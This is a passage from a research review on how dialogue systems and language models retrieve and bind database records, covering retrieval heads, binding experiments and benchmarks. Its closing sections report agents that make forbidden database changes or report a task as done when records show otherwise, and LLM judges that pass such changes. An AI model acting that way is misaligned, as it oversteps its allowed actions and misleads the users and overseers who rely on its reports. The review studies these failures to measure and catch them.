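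Earlier recommendations also distract these systems. When a user has heard about four restaurants and wants to book one, the conversation still contains the names of the other three. In *LLM-Enhanced Query Generation and Retrieval Preservation for Task-Oriented Dialogue*, Chen, Dong and colleagues (2025) have a network write a short search query first, as Q-TOD does. They had few human-written queries to train on, so they asked three language models to write more and kept those on which the models largely agreed. After retrieval, a language model picks the most relevant records and attributes, then names them in the generator's prompt.

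Chen and colleagues' system has an entity F1 of 79.4 on CamRest, 71.0 on the in-car data and 54.4 on MultiWOZ. They present all three as the best results so far, but they compare their system with the smaller MAKER. The larger MAKER had already reached 71.3 on the in-car data and 54.7 on MultiWOZ, so scores on those two datasets had hardly changed in two years.

### Sending a query to a database

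Older pipelines also choose whole records, but they use an explicit query. In the table of eight places, the query *type = gas station* returns only Valero's row.

Language models now do much of this work, but the basic order is the same. In *UBAR*, Yang, Li and Quan (2020) trained GPT-2 on whole conversations in which each turn lists the user's message, the current request (the *belief state*), the database result, the system's next action and the reply. In *DarwinTOD* (2026), a language-model agent updates the belief state, decides whether it needs a query and can select an entity from the results. *Collaborative and Proactive Management of Task-Oriented Conversations* (2025) describes a search that retrieves records that match a fixed set of attributes, then ranks them by the user's other preferences.

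A query can do some things that are hard for a learned retriever. It can return nothing when no record fits, whereas MAKER still returns its top records. It can also sort by distance. MAKER scores each record separately, so to find the nearest store, it would have to learn from text that every extra mile should lower a record's score.

The weak point is the request, because if the network writes *type = hospital* for a driver who wants gas, the database returns the hospital. *BORT* (Sun, Bao and colleagues, 2022) describes how an error in the belief state carries over into the reply, especially when training data is scarce. The error analysis of AuGPT pointed to the same component as its largest source of failures. Training the network to write these requests also usually requires annotated dialogues, which KB-Retriever, ECO and MAKER avoid to differing degrees.

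A correct query doesn't guarantee a correct reply either. DAMD, the pipeline that Madotto and colleagues tested, had an inform score of 85.4 under the usual scorer, which evaluates replies that still contain placeholders. When a program filled in the placeholders and a different scorer evaluated the finished text, DAMD scored 72.1, almost the same as the 72.6 for GPT-2 with the table stored in its weights. The change of scorer may explain part of the drop, but the comparison gives no evidence that an explicit query made replies more reliable.

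### When the choice is wrong

The main objection to choosing the record first is that a wrong choice makes the whole reply wrong. Suppose a network finds the right record 80% of the time. If it chooses separately for a name and an address, and the errors are independent, 64% of its replies will have both values right, 32% will have one right and one wrong, and 4% will have both wrong. If it chooses once for both, 80% will be entirely right and 20% will be entirely about another place. A single choice gives more correct replies in this example, but every wrong reply coherently describes the wrong place.

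A wrong answer is sometimes easier to catch when all of it comes from the same record. A driver who needs gas and hears "Stanford Childrens Health is located at 899 Ames Ct" can tell that the system has misunderstood, but "Valero is located at 899 Ames Ct" gives no sign of the error. This advantage is lost if the reply leaves out the name or if the records are alike. A driver who asks about dinner with Alex and hears only the time of dinner with Ana has no reason to doubt the answer.

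The 80% is close to what real retrievers achieve. In *Retrieval-Generation Alignment*, the retriever ranked the right record first in 80.7% of cases on MultiWOZ. "Right" here means the record that matches the human reply, so in some of the other 19.3% the retriever may have picked an equally good hotel or restaurant. When the retriever returned seven records from the merged table, they included the right one about 93% of the time. Using only the top record therefore leads to more wrong choices, while giving the generator all seven risks mixing them.

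Requests that fit several records make the choice harder still. Huang and colleagues divided their MultiWOZ test samples by how many records matched the user's goal:

| Matching records | Share of test samples | ECO's inform score | ECO's entity F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 46.0% | 91.7 | 61.1 |
| Several | 54.0% | 76.8 | 31.0 |

Entity F1 was bound to fall, because it counts only the place that the human clerk chose as correct. Inform fell by 15 points, even though it counts any place that fits, so having several should have made the task easier. This suggests that ECO chooses less well when many records look suitable, although the two groups may differ in other ways, such as the kind of place the user wants.

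In ECO, Huang and colleagues assume that each turn concerns one record, and they leave turns with several to future work. Some requests need more than one record, such as the one about "my optometrist appointment" when the calendar has three. The human assistant copied the three companions' names from the table, but KB-Retriever can't, because it discards two of the appointments before it starts to write.

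## Experiments inside language models: how they link a name to its facts and lose the link

Most of the newer systems write their replies with a pretrained language model, which has no pointer and no gate. The model can still copy an address exactly from a table in its input, even if that table was not in its training data. Some researchers have studied the internals of such models to find out which parts copy the address and how a name stays linked to its own address.

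Llama-3.1-8B, a typical language model from Meta with 8 billion parameters, has 32 layers and keeps a vector for every token of its input. Each layer adds to these vectors in two steps. First, *attention heads* bring in information from earlier tokens, using softmax weights like those of a pointer. Each layer has 32 heads, so the model has 1,024 in total, and each computes its own weights. Then a *feed-forward network* works on each token's vector separately. This network seems to hold much of what the model learned in training. The last token's vector after the final layer determines the next word.

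### The heads that copy

Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Retrieval Head Mechanistically Explains Long-Context Factuality*, looked for attention heads that behave like the copy mechanism in Gu and colleagues' 2016 network. They hid a sentence in a long, unrelated text and asked the model a question about it. One hidden sentence said that the best thing to do in San Francisco was to eat a sandwich in Dolores Park. A head was credited with copying a token if, as the model wrote that token, the head gave its highest attention weight to the same token in the hidden sentence. The head's *retrieval score* is the share of the hidden sentence that it copied in this way, averaged over about 600 tests.

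Wu and colleagues call a head a *retrieval head* if it scores above 0.1. In each of the models they examined, from four families, only about 3% to 6% of heads met this threshold, and between 45% and 73% never copied anything. Switching off the top 50 retrieval heads brought every model's score on the test below 50 out of 100, while switching off 50 random heads lowered scores much less. A model without its retrieval heads still wrote fluently but answered incorrectly, recommending going to the beach.

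They saw three kinds of error, which correspond to faults in dialogue systems:

- **Incomplete retrieval** is an omission. It appeared when they switched off only the strongest heads.
- **Hallucination** is an invented value. The retrieval heads put most of their weight on the very first token of the input, which carries little information.
- **Wrong extraction** resembles a wrong-entity error. The retrieval heads were active but focused on the wrong part of the text.

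Wrong extraction happened even with every head switched on, though Wu and colleagues don't say how often. Their test is easier than finding a fact in a table in one respect, because the rest of the text has nothing to do with the question, whereas a table with one gas station and one hospital contains two addresses.

#### Which heads count

Later work confirms that a small share of heads does the copying, but different detection methods pick out partly different heads. Bayram (2026), in *Does RoPE Prevent or Degrade Retrieval Heads?*, classified 4% to 9% of heads in four models as retrieval heads. In OLMo-2-7B, one of the four, switching off the 87 detected heads reduced recall of a hidden passcode from 100% to zero, while switching off 87 random heads had no effect. But two detection methods agreed on only 47% of the heads in that model and 22% in another.

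Counting literal copies can also miss heads that find the right passage without copying from it. Zhang, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking*, measured how much attention each head directs from the question to the passage that answers it. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of the top 32 heads by this measure were also among the top 32 by copying. Switching off the heads chosen by attention made the model fail almost completely on the hidden-sentence test, while switching off those chosen by copying did much less damage. *Focus Directions Make Your Language Models Pay More Attention to Relevant Contexts* (2025) reports a similar split in a smaller model, where only 5 of the top 20 heads that steer attention towards relevant text were also top retrieval heads. Finding a record and copying a value from it may therefore depend on partly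 different heads.

The active heads also change from one token to the next. Lin, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, found that about 13 heads in Llama-3.1-8B were copying at an average step, but 238 did so at some point. Of the heads active at either of two consecutive steps, only 28% were active at both. Switching off the heads that were copying at each step did more harm than switching off the same number of heads that copy most on average. This was partly to be expected, because Lin and colleagues chose the first group by checking which heads were copying that token.

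If the same holds for tables, partly different heads copy the name and the address in a reply, so the model, like GLMP, has no single step that selects a row for the whole reply. However, it processes the name it has just written before it copies the address, which GLMP does not do.

#### Switching heads off rarely imitates a wrong record

Huang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Contextual Faithfulness of Large Language Models via Retrieval Heads-Induced Optimization*, had models write paragraph-long answers based on several documents. One answer, from OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, looks like a mixed-record response. In the documents, yellow eyes are a flaw in Russian Blue show cats, but the answer attributes yellow eyes to the British Blue.

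When Huang and colleagues switched off retrieval heads in the Llama-2 models, the answers became less faithful, and the errors resembled those the models made with the heads on. Most were incomplete answers, and fabrications were the next most common. Weak copying therefore seems to explain omissions and fabrications better than it explains facts attached to the wrong entity.

Training can also target retrieval heads. In *From Interpretability to Performance*, Ma and Okazaki (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B to prefer its normal answers to those it gave with its retrieval heads switched off. Its average score on tasks with very long inputs rose from 46.4 to 48.7. The same training with other heads switched off raised it to 47.2, so about two thirds of the gain came from the choice of heads. Gains were smaller in models whose copying is spread over more heads.

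### Copied facts and remembered facts

A language model can also take a fact from its training instead of its input, as GPT-2 probably did when it gave correct addresses without a table. Sun, Zang and colleagues (2024), in *ReDeEP*, looked for traces of both sources in answers that Llama-2-7B based on retrieved documents. They computed two scores for each token of an answer:

- The *context score* takes the document tokens to which a head gives most weight, and measures how similar their final vectors are to that of the token in the answer.
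- The *knowledge score* measures how much a feed-forward network changes the model's predictions for the next word.

Answers with unsupported claims had lower context scores than truthful ones in 1,006 of the 1,024 heads, and higher knowledge scores in the later layers. Usually the heads had attended to the relevant text, but the model lost the information before it wrote the word. To test for a causal link, Sun and colleagues added noise to the attention of the copying heads and, separately, amplified the later feed-forward networks. Both changes lowered the probability of truthful answers more than the same changes to other heads and layers did.

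The two scores are only rough measures, as Sun and colleagues acknowledge. *InterpDetect* (2025) builds a new error detector on them, but *LUMINA* (2025) objects that they had been shown only to correlate with errors, not to measure how much a model uses its context or its memory. *FACTUM* (2026) adds that ReDeEP wrongly treats the two sources as independent. The heads' roles may not be stable either. *Memory vs. Context?* (2026) reports that heads that favoured context and heads that favoured memory switched roles after a slight change in the conflict between context and memory. Adjusting a single head is therefore an unreliable way to make a model use the facts in its table.

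Wrong-entity errors pose a more basic difficulty. Remembered facts can explain an invented value, but a model that gives the hospital's address for the gas station may have copied accurately from the wrong row, in which case the fault is in the link between the gas station and its address. The model's context score would probably be high, because the tokens the head weights most heavily are the ones the model writes.

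### Transplanting a vector from one prompt to another

Researchers call the link between a name and its facts *binding*. The fullest study of it, *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025), uses prompts that contain a short list of statements followed by a question. In one prompt, Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Tim loves.

In lists of seven groups, position alone predicted the models' behaviour poorly. Earlier studies had concluded that a model finds the answer by position, for example by identifying that Tim is in the fourth group and then retrieving the drink from that group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues note that the best evidence for this came from lists of only two or three groups.

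A correct answer doesn't show which method the model used, because every sensible method gives "tea". So the researchers ran the model on a second prompt, with the pairs rearranged and a different question. This time Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and the question is what Ann loves.

They took the vector of the last token from a middle layer of this second run. Then they ran the first prompt again, put the vector in the same place, and let the remaining layers continue. Those layers still had the original list to draw on, but their instructions for what to fetch came from the question about Ann. The answer shows what those instructions were:

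| What the vector contains | Answer to the first prompt | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A position: the second group | jam | Ann is second in the other prompt, and Joe, who loves jam, is second in this one |
| The name in the question: Ann | ale | Ann loves ale in this list |
| A direct pointer to the answer: pie | pie | The pointer finds "pie" in this list as well |
| None of these | tea | The original question about Tim still decides |

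Gur-Arieh and colleagues call the first three the *positional*, *lexical* and *reflexive* mechanisms. The transplant has to be done at the right layer. In Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, the last token's vector holds this kind of information in layers 16 to 18. In later layers, it contains the answer itself, so transplanting it only carries the answer over.

#### Why a model needs a direct pointer

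The reflexive mechanism is needed because these models read from left to right, so a token can draw only on the tokens before it. In "Tim loves tea", the vector for "tea" can include "Tim", so the model can answer "What does Tim love?" by looking for the item that carries his name. But the vector for "Tim" can't include "tea", which comes later. To answer "Who loves tea?", the model stores a pointer to "Tim" at the word "tea", retrieves it when processing the question, and follows it back to "Tim".

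The result would be the same if the vector already held the answer. To rule this out, the researchers changed the second prompt so that Ann loved cod, which isn't in the first list. The model did not answer "cod", so the vector held a pointer with no matching item in the first list. When they transplanted the vector one layer later, the model did answer "cod".

Both situations would come up in a table with the columns name, type and address. If the driver asks for the address of the gas station, the answer comes after the type, so the lexical mechanism could find it. If the driver asks which place sells gas, the answer is the name, which comes before the type, so the model would need the pointer. This assumes that models handle table rows as they handle these sentences, which the study didn't test.

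### Position blurs in the middle of a list

Gur-Arieh and colleagues repeated the transplants with 20 groups in a list, using nine Gemma, Qwen and Llama models with 2 to 72 billion parameters. Every model did at least two of the ten tasks, and two models did all ten. The tasks included scenarios about people putting objects in rooms and musicians playing instruments.

Throughout, when the vector pointed to a group at the start or end of the list, position almost alone determined the answer. When it pointed to a group in the middle, the answer came from exactly that position only about 20% of the time. Some of the other answers followed the name or the direct pointer, and most of the rest came from groups near that position, with closer groups more likely.

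The researchers then wrote a formula for the score that group $i$ gets:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}\big(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2\big) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the groups that the position, the name and the direct pointer indicate. A bracket is 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise, so the name and the pointer each raise the score of only one group. The positional term is a bell curve around $i_P$, whose width $\sigma$ depends on where in the list $i_P$ lies. For example, each neighbouring group would get 14% of the peak value at a width of half a place, and 88% at a width of two places. At the larger width, position hardly distinguishes the right group from its neighbours. The weights for the name and the pointer also vary with the place in the list.

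The team fitted the formula to Gemma-2-2B's behaviour on the music task, then tested it on combinations of the three positions left out of the fitting. The table gives the similarity between the predicted and actual probabilities, where 1 means identical. The columns separate questions that asked for the first, second or third item in a group, such as the musician, style or instrument.

| Version of the formula | First item | Second item | Third item |
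|---|---|---|---|
| All three terms | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.94 |
| All three, but position favours one group only | 0.86 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| Without position | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Without the name | 0.94 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Without the direct pointer | 0.69 | 0.87 | 0.92 |
| Position alone, favouring one group only | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.45 |
| Equal chances for all groups | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.49 |

The paper's summary reports the full formula's average score of 0.95 as "95% agreement". This doesn't mean the formula or the model gets 95% of answers right, and the scale is generous, since assuming equal chances for all groups scores about 0.5. Comparing the rows is more informative. The older account, in which position singles out one group, scores lower than assuming equal chances. Letting position spread to neighbouring groups adds about 0.1 to the score of a formula that already has the other two terms.

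Removing the name has the largest effect when the question is about the last item, and removing the pointer has the largest effect when it is about the first. This pattern would be expected from reading left to right.

#### More groups, longer texts

In lists of 3 to 20 groups, position became less reliable for groups in the middle as the number of groups grew. Longer lists also contain more words, so the researchers padded the shorter ones with filler sentences to equal length. The results barely changed, so the number of groups matters more than the number of words.

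Very long fillers, with up to 500 tokens between neighbouring groups and about 10,000 in all, reduced the name's influence on the answer and slightly increased that of position. But the information about position also became vaguer, and it was almost useless for the first half of the list, apart from the first group. Gur-Arieh and colleagues suggest that this may help explain why language models often overlook information in the middle of long texts.

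### How far this explains a neighbour's address

If a model tracks position imprecisely and its other two signals weaken, it should tend to pick a value from a nearby record. This prediction doesn't apply to GLMP, because its triples carry no mark of their position.

However, the spread to neighbouring groups appears when researchers force the three signals to disagree, so it is not an error rate. In an ordinary prompt, all three favour the same group. When the researchers made the transplanted position agree with the name or the pointer, the model consistently gave the corresponding answer. In one set of ordinary prompts, about objects in boxes, accuracy was 98%.

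The prompts are also simpler than most tables. No item occurs twice in a list, so the study doesn't cover two coffee shops, three places with heavy traffic or two people with the same name. People do share names in practice, and *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents* (2026) mentions models that email the wrong Alex. A six-row in-car table is near the short end of the tested range, where linking by position still works fairly well. The merged MultiWOZ table, with 223 records, is far longer than any list tested. One could check the prediction by counting the rows between the right record and the one a system used, then shuffling the rows and counting again.

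Some evidence suggests that models keep track of position in real tables too. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* (2026) describes internal features that mark the row and column number in tables written as plain text. *A Closer Look into LLMs for Table Understanding* (2026) found that attention narrows to a few cells in the middle layers. When asked which nation won the most gold medals, Llama-3.1-8B focused on the "China" cell and the "Gold" heading. But in an example from *From Table to Cell* (2026), another model's attention was scattered over irrelevant rows when asked about plants in Algeria.

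#### The neighbour's facts are present but unused

Bogdan and Lindsey (2026) found in *Slot Machines* that facts about neighbouring entities share the same vectors, but that this causes little confusion between the entities. They gave Qwen3-32B descriptions of eight characters, each with a trait such as patience or bravery, and trained a *probe*, a simple classifier that tries to read information out of the model's vectors. The probe could read two traits from the tokens that described one character: that character's own and the previous character's. The two traits were stored in nearly unrelated directions, so they didn't interfere with each other.

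Transplants that changed the second copy, the information about Alice in Bob's tokens, affected the model's answer to "Who came after Alice?" but not its answer to a question about who was tall. For the question about height, the model relied on Alice's own tokens. A fact can therefore be present next to the wrong name without the model using it in a lookup.

The arrangement fails when a sentence links one word to two names, as in "Alice prepares and Bob consumes food". When a second sentence reversed the roles for drinks, Qwen3-32B was barely better than chance at identifying who prepared what. Most models were almost perfect when each fact had its own sentence. Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro mostly succeeded even with the combined sentences, so newer models may have a better way to store such links. For weaker models, putting each record's facts in separate sentences should be safer than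 combining two records in one.

### Errors without any transplant

To study mistakes that models make on their own, Ravulapalli, Chadha and Hari (2026), in *Legible Failures*, gave 16 models lists of eight nouns, each paired with an action word. Each prompt then had 64 random tokens and a question about one of the nouns. Accuracy ranged from 11% for the smallest model to 98% for the largest, which has 14 billion parameters. These are small open models and the random tokens make the task artificial, so the figures are weak evidence about current assistants. An incorrect answer could also be a word from outside the list, so not every error was a wrong pairing.

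Even after an incorrect answer, the right one was often still inside the model. In the 14 models with enough errors to analyse, a probe recovered the correct word in a median of 29% of failed trials, and in 65% in the best model, compared with 12.5% for a random pick from the eight listed words. The researchers also kept the list the same and asked about each noun in turn. In 15 of the 16 models, the probe found the word paired with the noun in the question more often than chance, so it wasn't just picking up a recent word.

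*Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026) reports a similar result from other artificial tasks. When models failed, they usually gave a wrong candidate rather than no answer, and in one case a probe recovered the right value in 74% of the errors. Some wrong-entity errors may therefore happen after the model has found the right value. Sun and colleagues reached the same conclusion about text that copying heads had found.

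Ravulapalli and colleagues then used the probe to correct the models. Whenever the probe's answer differed from the model's, they pushed the model's vector towards the probe's answer. This raised accuracy in all eight models tested, by 16.8 points on average. One small model went from 32% to 75%, but two that were already near 90% gained at most two points. The correction also made between 3% and 36% of the originally correct answers wrong. The method requires access to the model's internal vectors, and a version with fixed settings worked poorly on four other small models.

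A simpler repair is to repeat the relevant fact just before the question. In *Attention Deficits*, this raised a 3-billion-parameter model's score from 0 to 399 correct answers out of 400 when the original fact was far back in the text. But the experimenters already knew which fact to repeat, whereas a dialogue system would first have to choose the right record.

Errors may be harder to repair when a fact changes during a conversation. When a later instruction replaced a noun's action word, Ravulapalli and colleagues' probe did little better than guessing on the failed trials, even in a model where it had otherwise worked well. Telling the model that later instructions override earlier ones didn't help. Similarly, when a driver moves an appointment from 2pm to 4pm, two times are linked to one event and only the new one is correct.

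## Tests of large language models that read records from a prompt or a tool

A language model can get its records from a table its builders put in the prompt or from a tool it calls, such as a restaurant search. Tests of these two setups report failure rates from 0% to 97%. Most of that range comes from differences in how the tests define failure, and none of them counts wrong-entity errors separately.

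### Filling in the blanks of a conversation

The 97% comes from an experiment by Labruna and colleagues, who also built the constraint solver for checking conversations. They replaced the values in 950 MultiWOZ dialogues with 9,281 blanks, about ten per dialogue. Each language model received a dialogue with its table and had to fill every blank from the table, without any training on the task.

The solver then graded each dialogue, passing it only if its values satisfied every rule at once. To grade single values, the solver found the closest valid version of the dialogue and counted how many of the model's values matched it. The researchers also tried simple methods that ignore the conversation.

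| How the blanks were filled | Dialogues fully consistent | Values right |
|---|---|---|
| Random value from the table | 1% | 2% |
| Random value of the right type | 1% | 12% |
| Most frequent value in the table | 1% | 11% |
| Most frequent value of the right type | 6% | 23% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3% | 8% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 11% | 37% |
| GPT-4o | 14% | 41% |
| o1 | 14% | 42% |

Taken literally, the result means that GPT-4o got 59% of the values wrong. It is unlikely to do this badly in ordinary replies. The expert who counted correct entities for Madotto and colleagues found only 27% wrong in the MultiWOZ replies of GPT-2, a far weaker model from 2019. Llama was correct less often than a random value of the right type would be, so it probably had trouble with the task's format as well as with the table.

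The test is much harder than answering a user, mainly because the user's words also contain blanks. In one example, the table lists two Italian restaurants, Mario and Napoli. The user asks for "[blank]" food in any area, and the system replies that there are no "[blank]" restaurants. The completed dialogue has "Italian" in both blanks, which makes the system's reply false.

In a real conversation, the user would already have named a cuisine, and the system would only have to look it up. Here the model must choose the user's cuisine so that a later sentence is true. The table has only Italian food, so the sentence is true only for a cuisine outside the table, and the prompt forbids choosing one.

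Denials like this one affect only 3% of the values, while statements about how many places match affect 46%. These statements pose a similar problem because the model has to count the rows that fit a request while it is still making up the request.

The pass rate is also a poor measure of how well a model reads the table. When Labruna and colleagues dropped all three rules that compare a dialogue with the table, the share of dialogues that passed rose only to 23%. The other 77% still broke a rule about the conversation, such as the rule that a value must stay the same when a speaker refers back to it. The rule that comes closest to detecting mixed records requires that a single record have all the stated values. Dropping only that rule raised the pass rate to 15%, but this doesn't prove that mixing was rare, because a dialogue that also breaks another rule still fails.

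Some dialogues may have been impossible to pass. Labruna and colleagues group the dialogues by number of valid solutions, but the groups cover only 744 of the 950. If the other 206 have no valid solution, a model that fills every blank from the table must fail them, and the highest possible pass rate is 78%. These 206 dialogues contain 31% of the values. If all those values were counted as wrong, GPT-4o got about 59% of the remaining values right, compared with 41% of all values.

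The errors are also concentrated in some dialogues. If each value had an independent 41% chance of being right, about one dialogue in 6,000 would be fully consistent, but one in seven of GPT-4o's were. Models did better on dialogues with many valid solutions, which explains part of the difference between dialogues.

All four models are also old by now. The strongest, GPT-4o and o1, date from 2024.

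### When the database returns the wrong thing

Alijanpour Shalmani, Rezvani Boroujeni and Yuan (2026), in *When the Database Fails*, tested a more common situation, in which a model uses a database result to reply to a user's request. They compared a working database with three deliberate failures: records from the wrong domain, no records, and a timeout or server error.

One test used the opening requests of 400 dialogues from MultiWOZ and 400 from SGD, which covers 20 domains, including flights, events and media. The models were small, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, and came from six open families.

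Each model was tested with three prompts. One gave no special instructions, and another told the model not to make things up and to admit failures. The third was a structured prompt that told the model what to do for each database status and not to invent venue names, booking references or confirmations. When records came from the wrong domain, the correct response was to notice the mismatch and check with the user.

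The table gives the share of replies with unsupported claims, averaged over the six models.

| What the database returned | MultiWOZ: no instructions | MultiWOZ: structured prompt | SGD: no instructions | SGD: structured prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records from the wrong domain | 47.8% | 20.8% | 31.0% | 17.0% |
| An error message | 39.7% | 14.2% | 29.0% | 14.0% |
| Nothing | 34.3% | 26.3% | 23.0% | 18.0% |
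| A valid result | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Alijanpour Shalmani and colleagues call the wrong domain the hardest case, and it was when models had no instructions. With the structured prompt, however, models made more unsupported claims when the database returned nothing than in the wrong-domain case.

The paper's headline figure also needs correcting. It gives the rate without instructions as 30.5% of failure turns on MultiWOZ, but this matches the average of all four conditions, including the one where nothing failed. The average of the three failure conditions is a third higher, at 40.6%, and the structured prompt still halves it, to 20.4%.

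The effect of the structured prompt depends heavily on the model, so a builder can't assume that a prompt tested on one model will work on another. Over all four conditions on MultiWOZ, the prompt cut DeepSeek-R1's error rate from 37.8% to 5.8%, but Phi-3's only from 44.5% to 35.2%. On SGD, it raised Phi-3's error rate from 32.2% to 37.0%.

#### What the detector counts

A program found the unsupported claims by searching the replies for certain text patterns. The researchers also had nine people judge 60 of the replies to failed queries. The judges looked for explicit claims of a booking, a confirmation or a specific database result that the database hadn't returned. Their percentages correspond to these counts:

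| Prompt | Replies judged | Replies with a false claim |
|---|---|---|
| No special instructions | 21 | 4 |
| Told to admit failures | 19 | 2 |
| Structured prompt | 20 | 0 |

The judges ranked the three prompts in the same order as the program did, but they found far fewer errors. They differed most on replies to empty results, where the judges found no false claims in any of the 19 replies, while the program flagged a quarter to a third under the two prompts in the larger table. The two definitions differ somewhat, but the program probably also flags replies that people would consider harmless. The 47.8% is therefore more useful for comparing prompts than as a rate of real errors.

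The 0% for valid results means that the program found no invented results when the database worked. It doesn't measure wrong-record errors, because the program looks only for results that are absent from what the database returned. If the database returns several hotels and the reply gives one hotel's address for another, the address is present and the reply passes.

Testing only the opening request also excludes mistakes caused by the conversation history. The user hasn't yet rejected any hotels or changed cities, and there are no earlier recommendations to confuse with the new one.

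### Replacing names with labels

Even when the database works, a language model may ignore the result and answer from memory. Sheikhi, Huang and Zaïane (2025), in *Improving LLM's Attachment to External Knowledge In Dialogue Generation Tasks*, tried to prevent this by having a second model replace each name in the conversation and its facts with a type and a number, such as "Person1", before the first model replies. The first model may have learned a lot about Robert Downey Jr. in training, but its only information about "Person1" is in the prompt.

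They tested the idea on OpenDialKG, the conversations about films, books, music and sport. To score a reply, they took the triple it should use and removed the object, as in (Game of Thrones, written by, ?). Another language model then looked for the words in the reply that fill the gap, and an F1 score measured how far those words overlapped with the right answer.

They also tried a more detailed prompt. The results for three sizes of DeepSeek-R1 show the two changes separately and together:

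| Model size | Original names | Original names, detailed prompt | Labels | Labels, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion | 76.0 | 79.1 | 76.4 | 80.5 |
| 14 billion | 84.8 | 87.0 | 89.2 | 89.9 |
| 32 billion | 85.6 | 87.7 | 89.8 | 90.7 |

The smallest model gained more from the detailed prompt than from the labels, while the larger ones gained more from the labels. Across the study's seven models, labels raised the score by 0.3 to 6.0 points. An automatic measure of how natural the replies sounded fell by at most 3.5 points.

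Part of the gain may come from easier scoring. A model might shorten "Robert Downey Jr." to "RDJ", which shares no words with the full name, but it is unlikely to vary "Person1". The scores are also somewhat inflated. Sheikhi and colleagues gave their scorer sentences such as "George R.R. Martin is not found in the database" and asked who wrote the work in question. The scorer wrongly accepted the sentence as an answer in 21% of such cases.

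The more important limit for a booking assistant is that each prompt contained only facts chosen for that conversation. The model could add a remembered fact or leave out a supplied one, but it didn't have to pick the right record from several similar ones. Labels might make that choice harder, since "Restaurant1" and "Restaurant2" look more alike than "Taberna" and "Beirut". The method addresses values that come from the model's memory, and its effect on wrong-record errors is unknown.

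### Picking one of several near-identical items

A test called MRCR (multi-round co-reference resolution) comes closer to the problem of similar records. According to LLM Stats' *OpenAI-MRCR*, the model reads a long artificial conversation that contains similar pieces of writing, then has to reproduce a particular one, such as the second of several poems about tapirs.

Scores on the version with eight similar items rose quickly during 2026. *Long Context Benchmarks* (2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, a model that Anthropic released early in the year, a score of 76% at a length of one million tokens. In September, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reported these results for two of the company's own models:

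| Length of the conversation | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| 256,000 to 512,000 tokens | 91.5% | 100% |
| 512,000 to 1 million tokens | 73.8% | 96.3% |

Tables for dialogue systems are much shorter than the conversations in these results. If a record takes about 50 tokens, the merged MultiWOZ table of 223 records takes about 11,000 tokens, less than a twentieth of the length of the shortest conversations. Length alone should not, then, make a model like GPT-6 Astra give the wrong address.

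MRCR has eight similar items, while the merged table has 223 records, many of them hotels and restaurants in the same city. In the binding experiments of Gur-Arieh and colleagues, adding groups to a list made a model's tracking of position less precise, and adding filler words had a much smaller effect. A perfect score with eight items in a very long text is therefore weaker evidence about performance with 223 items in a short one.

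MRCR questions also differ from a driver's requests in that they identify an item by its order in the conversation, and exactly one item is right. When a driver asks for the gas station, or for a cheap restaurant in the north, the model has to compare attributes, and several records may fit.

OpenAI also reports each score at whichever effort setting gave the best result. A car assistant has to answer within a second or two, so its builders may choose a faster setting or a smaller model. The small models in the fault-injection study may be closer to what such an assistant can run that quickly.

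### Agents that change records

Choosing the wrong record does more damage when the assistant can act on it. If a driver asks to cancel dinner with Alex and the assistant cancels dinner with Ana, it may still reply "Your dinner with Alex is cancelled". The driver expects that reply, so the error is visible only in the calendar.

Newer tests therefore examine the database after the conversation. Cao (2026), in *CRM-Agent-Bench*, presents 555 tasks in customer relationship management, where an agent looks up and edits a company's records while talking to a user. Each task has its own list of checks, which can cover:

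- the actions the agent takes, their order, and the arguments it passes to its tools, such as a customer number
- the reply to the user
- the records that should have changed
- the records that should have stayed the same

The last of these checks would catch a change to the wrong customer's record. A task counts as a success only if every check on its list passes.

Sixteen systems succeeded on between 64.3% and 83.6% of the tasks, so the best one failed 91 of the 555, or 16.4%. A system can fail a task by using a wrong record, missing a step or breaking a company rule. These checks therefore caught the best system using a wrong record in at most 16.4% of the tasks, and possibly far fewer.

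One successful attempt doesn't show that an agent is reliable. *The Agent Said It Was Done. The Database Disagreed* (Kundu, 2026) describes Microsoft's ThinkingBox, which grades agents on the records they leave behind and tests whether they can complete a task correctly twenty times in a row. If attempts are independent, an agent that succeeds 95% of the time has only a 36% chance of twenty straight successes, and one that succeeds 99% of the time has an 82% chance. A business that handles the same kind of request thousands of times a day needs this repeated test because even a 1% error rate affects many customers.

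### Checking with a second model

A deployed assistant has no answer key to be checked against, so many services have a second language model read the transcript and decide whether the assistant did its job. Im (2026), in *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, measured how far such a judge can replace comparing the final database with the correct one. The agents handled 2,160 airline and retail cases in tau2-bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations.

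When the judge graded the same case again, it gave the same verdict 98.2% of the time, but it agreed with the comparison against the correct database in only 56.2% of cases.

In 11 cases, the agent made a database change that the rules forbade. The judge passed at least 10 of them, even when it had the policy document. A stronger judge still passed 6. A simple program caught all 11 by comparing whether the database should have changed with whether it did.

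That program takes few resources to run, but as Im defines it, it checks only whether a change happened, not which record changed. If a customer asks to cancel one order and the agent cancels another, the error would pass because a change was due and one took place. Catching it requires comparing the order number as well.

Im also tried checkpoints that could verify, correct or stop an action before it went through, but they didn't significantly reduce the number of forbidden changes. Judging by the logs, this may be because the evidence summary given to the checkpoints left out the order's status and whether the customer had proved their identity. Without these facts, the checkpoints rejected valid requests.

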